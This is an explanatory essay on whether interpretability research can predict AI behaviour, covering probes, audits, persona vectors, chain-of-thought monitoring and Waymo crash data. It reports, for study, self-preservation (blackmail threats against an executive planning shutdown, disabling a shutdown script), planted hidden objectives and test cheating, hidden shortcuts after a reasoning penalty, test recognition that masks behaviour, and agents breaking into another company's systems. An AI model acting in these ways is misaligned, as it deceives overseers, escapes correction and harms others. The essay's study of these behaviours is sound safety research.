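Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses during training, developing from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

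Each step in such a chain makes sense afterwards, but a forecaster who knew only about the rapeseed flowers would have been unlikely to guess broccoli. An imaginative researcher can also find a connection between almost any two things. A better test is to write a description of what a neuron does and check whether it predicts when the neuron will fire on new material.

### Testing the descriptions

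In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported such tests on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For every token, the test set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, a standard measure of its errors in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

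Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model's loss is 2.0, it typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. A 2.9% rise takes the loss to 2.058 and that probability to about 12.8%, which is a small change on average. This doesn't mean that developers could delete 92.2% of the neurons, because a neuron that is weak for one token may be among the strongest for the next. The average loss could also rise only slightly even if the model became much worse at some skill that the test texts seldom required.

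The result also depends on which neurons researchers count. The model has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the test kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if the shared expert's neurons are included.

inneratom-ai then ran a similar test on 23 open models and worked out how many neurons each one needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Someone trying to follow everything that mattered in the largest model would therefore have about twenty times as much to read for each token.

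Tigges and colleagues next had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. They gave each description to another language model, which judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. This judge was right 95% of the time when the passages were either random text or text that made the neuron fire.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, most random passages will obviously be about something else, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The 95% figure can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge will probably identify the one where the neuron fires but also wrongly pick about 50 others, so only about 2% of its predictions that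 the neuron will fire will be right.

The third test measured how well a neuron's description could replace the neuron. Removing a neuron makes the model slightly worse. The researchers had a model read the neuron's description and simulate its activation for each token, then used the simulated activations in place of the real ones. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the most damage their method could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the method could repair at most 0.008 of that, the simulation would repair about 0.006.

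This is a more demanding test, because a vague description wouldn't give the right strengths. But the 73% concerns the effect of one neuron at a time. It doesn't mean that a model would keep 73% of its abilities if simulations replaced all its neurons, since errors in one layer would affect every later layer.

The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions contain information about what drives these neurons. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

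Shone and Dunlap's experiment, published two weeks later, supports the view that neurons are useful units. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore have several uses but serve only one at a time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

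### What the percentages leave out

In October, before Goodfire published its technical paper, Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. The November tests answer part of this objection, though mainly for individual neurons.

Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that he also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata's 90% refers to reading a neuron in the sense of naming what it responds to. A person may be able to do that and still be unable to follow how thousands of neurons produced an answer.

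Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops mathematical methods for understanding AI systems, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This figure is best read as a judgement, since it is hard to see how anyone could measure it precisely. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate could both be roughly right, just as someone with a list of job titles at a large company can know something about every employee but have no idea how the company sets its prices.

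Cammarata concedes that some people have taken the essay too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That question matters for reading a model because a list of single neurons leaves out the combinations.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A convincing explanation of a network can be completely wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to relate to the people's emotions.

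The neuroscientists had tested many small regions of the brain without allowing for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of finding a pattern that isn't there, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false patterns. Researchers can correct for this with ordinary statistics.

*Dead Salmons* shows that a similar mistake is easy to make with AI. It examines a version of BERT with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. A probe (a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations) could use this network's activations to predict, to some extent, whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can learn which numbers tend to go with "awful". The probe is using information about the words, which isn't evidence that the network judges films. Other researchers trained sparse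 autoencoders on random networks and also found features that looked interpretable.

Researchers can check a result by running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random copies, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This check is one clear advantage of studying machines, because neuroscientists can't make a version of a patient's brain with random connections.

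The paper's deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and random copies don't solve it. Suppose a lamp has two power cables, and either is enough to keep it lit. One engineer disconnects the second cable, sees that the lamp stays on and concludes that the first cable powers it. Another disconnects the first cable and concludes that the second powers it. Both explanations pass the engineers' tests, but each engineer would wrongly predict that the lamp will go out if the cable they identified breaks. Networks often have such backup paths, and the direct path from Dallas to Austin may be one.

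More varied experiments can reveal the second cable, and preferring simple explanations can rule out some alternatives. But *Dead Salmons* cites work on small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers had selected for accuracy and simplicity. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, with their uncertainty, instead of picking one.

Goodfire's tests are less open to the simplest version of this criticism. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in the network and measured how much each simulation restored the model's ability to predict text, which an untrained network doesn't have. The problem that several explanations can fit is harder to dismiss, because a description can predict when a neuron fires strongly and still be wrong about why.

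### How short an explanation can be

An AI Frontiers article argues that a good explanation of a large model may be too long for anyone to use. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, while people can keep only a few ideas in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same thing. The article quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture existed, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago.

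This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is weaker against explanations of particular answers, since the Dallas diagram fits on a page and yields a correct prediction about Sacramento. A long explanation can also be useful if people can search it like an encyclopedia, and AI agents can read much more of it than people can.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind Cammarata studied, and so about 3.3 million poles. Describing each pole in ten words would take about 33 million words, more than fifty times the length of *War and Peace*. The descriptions would take up about 200 megabytes. The model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes in their usual format, some 300 times as much, so the descriptions would have to leave out a great deal.

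AI Frontiers argues that what gets lost will often be the edge cases, the unusual situations that no simple rule covers, and that many of the risks lie there. Goodfire's results fit this worry to some extent. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fired, the more precisely they could describe it, and that strong firings mattered most to the model's output. This is encouraging for typical text, but the results don't show whether weak firings matter in unusual cases.

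The article favors starting with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study pressure systems without tracking every molecule of air. Its author works on such methods and has a stake in the comparison, just as Goodfire has a stake in favorable findings about neurons.

### From the parts to the whole

Even with a complete set of correct descriptions, a forecaster would still have to combine them. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token, they form about 41 billion pairs, and descriptions of individual neurons don't include how any two interact. Most pairs probably don't interact much, but someone has to find the ones that do.

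Small effects can also add up. Suppose the strongest neurons put one answer ahead of another by 0.5 points, and a forecaster ignores 10,000 weak neurons that each change the difference by 0.0001. If each weak neuron favours one answer or the other at random, together they will typically change the difference by only about 0.01, and the forecast will be right. If they all favour the second answer, they will change it by 1 point and reverse the result. The small average rise in loss in Goodfire's test suggests that weak neurons don't usually combine to reverse results, but an average can't show whether they do in the rare case that a safety team cares about.

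How much can be read also depends on the kind of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants Goodfire's methods tested on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The author suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps a forecaster predict the model's behavior more than just reading the prompt would. By that standard, knowing that a Colorado neuron will fire on a passage about Colorado is of little use.

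In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Hilton's colleague Michael Winer (2026) describes a more direct way to get from a network's parts to its overall behavior. ARC hopes to record the structure that a network acquires during training and use it to calculate how often the network will do something catastrophic. This calculation could work even if nobody had ever seen such a failure, whereas ordinary testing depends on one turning up. Developers could then train the model to bring the estimate down.

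ARC has not yet developed most of the methods this would need. The calculation would also require a description of the inputs the model will receive, because the same network can be safe with one group of users and dangerous with another. If the description left out a word that triggers hidden behavior, the estimate could be far too low even if ARC understood every neuron correctly.

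## Whether reading the inside improves prediction

Researchers can test whether reading a model's internals helps predict its behavior by giving two forecasters the same task and showing the internals to only one. The other can use everything the model outputs, including its written reasoning and the probabilities it assigned to its own words. If both forecast equally well, reading the internals hasn't improved prediction.

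Probes complicate this comparison because they use a model's internals without explaining them. Training a probe gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum separates, for example, right answers from wrong ones, and nobody has to know what any activation does. Anyone who claims that understanding a network improves prediction therefore has to show that it gives more accurate predictions than either probes or outputs alone.

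### Checking whether a model is using its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared all three approaches. They predicted whether a small Llama model would answer correctly on five tasks. They started with ordinary questions, then changed them in ways that shouldn't affect the answers but made the model fail more often.

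One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model can solve it by comparing the price with the lower limit, comparing it with the upper limit and answering yes if the price passes both tests. Earlier research had found that language models solve the task in much this way. Huang and colleagues used that knowledge in three steps:

1. They looked for the pattern of activations that carries the result of each comparison. For example, the model should answer yes for an $8 item with limits of $5 and $10, and no with limits of $5 and $7. If researchers copy the right pattern from the second run into the first, the answer should change to no. A search program finds the pattern for which such swaps work most reliably.
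2. They ran the model on a new question, such as one with prices in lira, and copied the same pattern from that run into runs on several questions that the model had already answered correctly.
3. They checked how often the model then gave the answer that the copied comparison implied. If it usually did, the model was probably solving the new question by its usual method, so they predicted that its answer would be correct.

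The main measure was AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These were the results for one change to each task, with the best score that any version of each method reached:

| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Check of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
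| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The mechanism check came first in eight of the ten altered tasks. On average, it improved the score by about 14% over earlier methods.

The mechanism check had much less of an advantage on ordinary questions. The probe scored 0.955 on prices in dollars, against 0.907 for the mechanism check, but changing the currency cut the probe's score to 0.627, probably because it had relied on signs of a correct answer that disappeared with the change. On the ordinary exam questions, the model's own confidence scored 0.810 and the mechanism check 0.785. These questions range from law to algebra and share little except that the model must choose an option, so the researchers knew only a small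 part of how the model answers them.

This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve prediction, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But someone has to find the mechanism first, and nobody has done that for most of what a chatbot does. The model also has to process the new question before the check can run, so the method is closer to checking an answer than to forecasting one days ahead. Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with forecasters that read only the question, such as the one with 18 scales.

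### When simple probes do better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped for a similar advantage from sparse autoencoders. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better in unfamiliar conditions than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false.

In the March 2025 test on harmful requests, an ordinary probe separated harmful messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, including messages unlike its training examples. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Probes also did worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful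 information.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who swapped activations to confirm that their patterns affected the answers to a particular task. An autoencoder finds features that help rebuild activations in general, so a feature with a sensible label may have little effect on the behaviour a forecaster cares about, and other parts of the network may matter more.

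A probe has a different weakness, because someone must decide what it should detect and then collect labelled examples. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. Safety researchers often need this, since they may suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a contest to find a model's hidden objective. Developers often use automatic judges to rate a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model to get high ratings from such judges by exploiting their supposed biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

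Three of the four teams found the objective. Knowing it could greatly improve their predictions. For example, someone who knows the judges' supposed tastes can predict that the model will add chocolate, even to a recipe nobody has tested. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, so the contest can't show how much of the difference came from reading the model's internals and how much from searching the data.

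A later benchmark allows a better comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

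An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it chatted with the model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful extra tools were black-box ones. In one, a helper model wrote many varied text fragments for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having the suspect write the user's side of a conversation raised it to 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answers raised it to 51.6%. These tools worked far better when a helper model used them on many prompts than when the agent used them itself.

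White-box tools raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. A tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty did especially badly, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. It often caused models to produce false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

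Two cases show why access to the internals doesn't always help. One model was sceptical of laws that regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 ordinary runs. With an autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and succeeded eight times. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded 15 times. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder revealed a relevant feature, for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and didn't think of the right explanation.

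More capable agents may make better use of such evidence. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training, because brief extra training tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise where black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

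Newer white-box tools may do better too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewarded the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately, so the descriptions had to contain much of the information in them. Agents that could read these descriptions did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They sometimes succeeded without the model's training data, which the successful teams in the 2025 contest had.

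### Predicting what training data will do

Developers would also like to know, before they use new training data, how it will change a model's character. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this. The researchers had a model answer the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to show a trait, such as flattery, and one telling it not to. The average difference between the model's activations under the two sets of instructions is the persona vector for that trait. They mainly studied flattery, malice and making things up.

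To assess a set of training examples, the researchers compared how far the model's activations lay along the vector for the set's answers and for the model's own answers to the same questions. Suppose a model has only two activations and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the set's answers produce average activations of 2 and 1, their score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the model's own answers produce averages of 0.5 and 0.25, their score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. The difference of 1.5 suggests that training on this set would strengthen the trait.

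Training sets with larger differences tended to produce models with stronger traits. The distance a model moved along a vector in training also correlated with how strongly it then showed the trait, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. Measuring that distance requires the trained model, so it explains a change after the fact. The vectors also picked out some harmful training examples that a language model had read and let through. This result is more useful to a forecaster, because in those cases the activations added information that a careful reading of the data had missed.

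Persona vectors seem to be fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the OLMo-3 model within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and those early vectors could still steer the finished model's behaviour. This makes it more plausible that a developer could measure a vector in one version of a model and use it to judge data for the next.

The vectors cover only traits that somebody has thought to measure. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested eight vectors on two kinds of training text that taught a model the same seven false facts. One kind came from instructions to assert the claim without ever qualifying it, and this was the kind that could make models misbehave more broadly. The vectors detected their own traits very well in separate tests, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds of text for all seven facts.

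Even that may have been luck. Text that asserts a claim without qualification already sounds compliant, so the vector might have detected the writing style rather than the later misbehaviour. A developer with the same eight vectors could not flag training data that caused an unexpected fault, as the insecure code did in GPT-4o.

Outputs alone can also help predict how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to adopt a persona on one topic and measured how often they showed it on that topic and on others. The two rates often followed a straight line after a standard conversion that turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into 1. On one possible line, a model that shows the persona in 50% of answers on the training topic would show it in 16% of answers on other topics, and a model that shows it in 84% of answers on the training topic would show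 it in 50% on the others.

Forecasters need several trained models to find the line, and its slope changes if developers train only some of a model's layers. But forecasters don't need to read any activations. Nobody has directly compared persona vectors with a line like this by using each to predict how the same new models will behave.

### Words that a model is disposed to use

To use persona vectors or probes, researchers must first choose what to look for. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method without this requirement, the "Jacobian lens", in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a list of words the model is disposed to use, immediately or later in the text.

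A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to each activation would affect the network's final activations, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

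To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by J and let the model's usual last step convert the result into a score for every token. Suppose a layer has two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.8, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.5. If the activations are 2 and 1, the lens gives "spider" a score of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1. (The real calculation also rescales the activations before the last step.)

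Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers "8" without writing the word "spider", but the lens lists "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China similarly changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. A researcher who knows that all four answers use one pattern can predict how the edit will affect each one.

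Much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Someone who relied on the lens would have predicted the author correctly but the language of the continuation wrongly. Anthropic estimates that the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, though without them its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

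The lens may be most useful for predicting behaviour outside tests. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, which suggests it had recognised the scenario as a test. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

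Anthropic had run into the same problem in its wider tests of the model. According to Nanda and colleagues, in some of these tests Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, largely because it was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% was a poor forecast of how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real, and nobody could have corrected it just by counting good answers. The 8% may be a better forecast, but nobody has checked it against the model's behaviour in real use. Changing a model's activations may also have side effects.

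*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how well the lens predicts whether a model will produce a marker of having recognised a test. The forecasts used the model's activations from just before it began to answer. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A readout based on a longer list scored 0.717, with 0.821 on one set of ordinary user conversations but only 0.516 on a set called Triggers. The lens can therefore give advance warning, but its accuracy depends heavily on the word list and the prompts.

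The lens also lists only single tokens, while many ideas take several words to express. In Sonnet 4.5, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that the lens's words describe what a pattern tends to make the model say across many contexts, which may differ from what the pattern does in the current one.

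Some of these faults can be fixed. The lens gives equal weight to every position in its 1,000 texts, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each, and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

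### Predicting from what models write

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and anyone who can see it may get a warning without reading any activations. It is often the easiest evidence to obtain. While working through a series of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, and DeepMind's team used the chain of thought to investigate the cause.

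Nanda and colleagues read the chain of thought and found that Gemini was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. If this explanation was right, clearer instructions should make the model allow the shutdown. They told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, and it complied every time. They stopped there because their explanation had made a correct prediction, and white-box methods would have required substantial resources on such a large model.

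Companies also use other AI systems to monitor chains of thought. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring, which wasn't running on those agents, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been a very useful forecast, but it is easier to say what a monitor would have caught when you already know what happened.

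But training can make a chain of thought less informative without improving the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for the shortcuts it wrote about in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

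Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even without such a penalty, a chain of thought is most informative when a model has to write things down to solve a problem. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning in their activations, without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

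This changes the baseline for judging interpretability. A tool that adds nothing to a complete and accurate chain of thought may add a lot to one that leaves out important steps. In Google's training run, for example, a probe for shortcuts could have been more useful after the penalty than before it, provided the penalty hadn't also changed the activations the probe relied on.

### Proofs and estimates without sampling

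Some researchers want a guarantee rather than just a better forecast, and a good explanation of a network could in principle provide one. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small networks built like language models that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list.

The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the right answers. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

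Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can show that a larger number always gets more attention than a smaller one by at least some margin, and that this margin is wide enough for the network to output the largest number. This argument covers a huge number of lists at once, so the proof doesn't have to check each one.

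Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs with a computer's help and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less than the networks' actual accuracy, but a proof based on a more faithful explanation of the network could guarantee a higher accuracy at the same length. Researchers can therefore use these proofs to score explanations unusually strictly, because a wrong explanation can't support a good guarantee.

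The method works less well when parts of a network follow no simple pattern, because a proof has to assume the worst case for each unexplained part. These worst cases add up from one step to the next, and they weakened the guarantees even for single-layer networks. A large language model has dozens of layers, and most of what it does has no specification that a proof could refer to.

The Alignment Research Center tries to calculate a good estimate instead of seeking a guarantee. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 100,000. A tester could observe each condition separately in a few million trials. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 10 billion, far too rare to find by ordinary testing. But if they always occur together, the real rate is one in 100,000, and an estimate that assumes independence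 is too low by a factor of 100,000. The centre's methods therefore have to capture how the parts of a network depend on one another.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They used language models with no more than four layers. One method extrapolated from the model's activations. The other sampled inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for that bias. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but the second did better, and it was an improved form of testing that needed relatively little understanding of the network.

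The centre has since set out to produce estimates that are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing, and far more accurate for rare disasters. These methods are still far from working on large models.

### How research groups changed course

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and feared that AI might become extremely powerful before researchers had learned to understand it.

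By the end of that year, Neel Nanda, the leader of DeepMind's team, no longer expected so much. The podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that Nanda saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't see a realistic way to provide the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

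In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues recommended that researchers choose an objective test for each project and try simple methods first, including black-box ones. They thought their own work on autoencoders had gone too slowly because they had measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and it wasn't clear what a small improvement in that accuracy meant. They learned much more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

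One commenter under their essay objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. To this commenter, everyone seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing ambitious goals. The two approaches are also less opposed than they sound, because Huang and colleagues could improve their forecasts only after other researchers had worked out how models solve those tasks.

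Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens.

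The team also continues some basic research, including on how models generalise from their training. Lindsey hopes that interpretability will help Anthropic anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. This is the hardest of the team's aims, because the future model doesn't exist yet and so has no activations to monitor. Researchers have to predict its behaviour from its training data and the activations of earlier versions, as in the work on persona vectors.

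## What deployed systems have done, compared with people

Once a system is in use, people can count what it does instead of forecasting it. These counts come from real conditions, which no test fully reproduces. The best comparison with people comes from driverless cars, because they do the same job as human drivers on the same streets. But nobody assigns journeys at random to human and machine drivers, and companies can keep many of their figures private.

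### Crashes per million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
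|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were other people's fault. The injury rate is based on about 180 crashes, but the serious-crash rate is based on only about three, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

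To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes that police recorded in the counties where the company operates by the miles people drove there. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmarks of this kind and covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

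People don't report all their crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. According to a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divide the recorded injury rate by 0.68. Even without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. The researchers don't correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are.

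Waymo doesn't yet claim a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, because its cars haven't driven far enough. By the 3/n rule, even 271 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for all American traffic.

### Who disputes the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had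 driven relatively little.

Waymo's own page reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period. Both figures may be right, so anyone who quotes one should say which crashes it covers.

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for them, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out. IIHS, for example, counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise but couldn't tell whether that was high for the distance its cars had driven. The good record belongs to the one company that chose to publish its mileage, and it may be weak evidence of how safe the others are.

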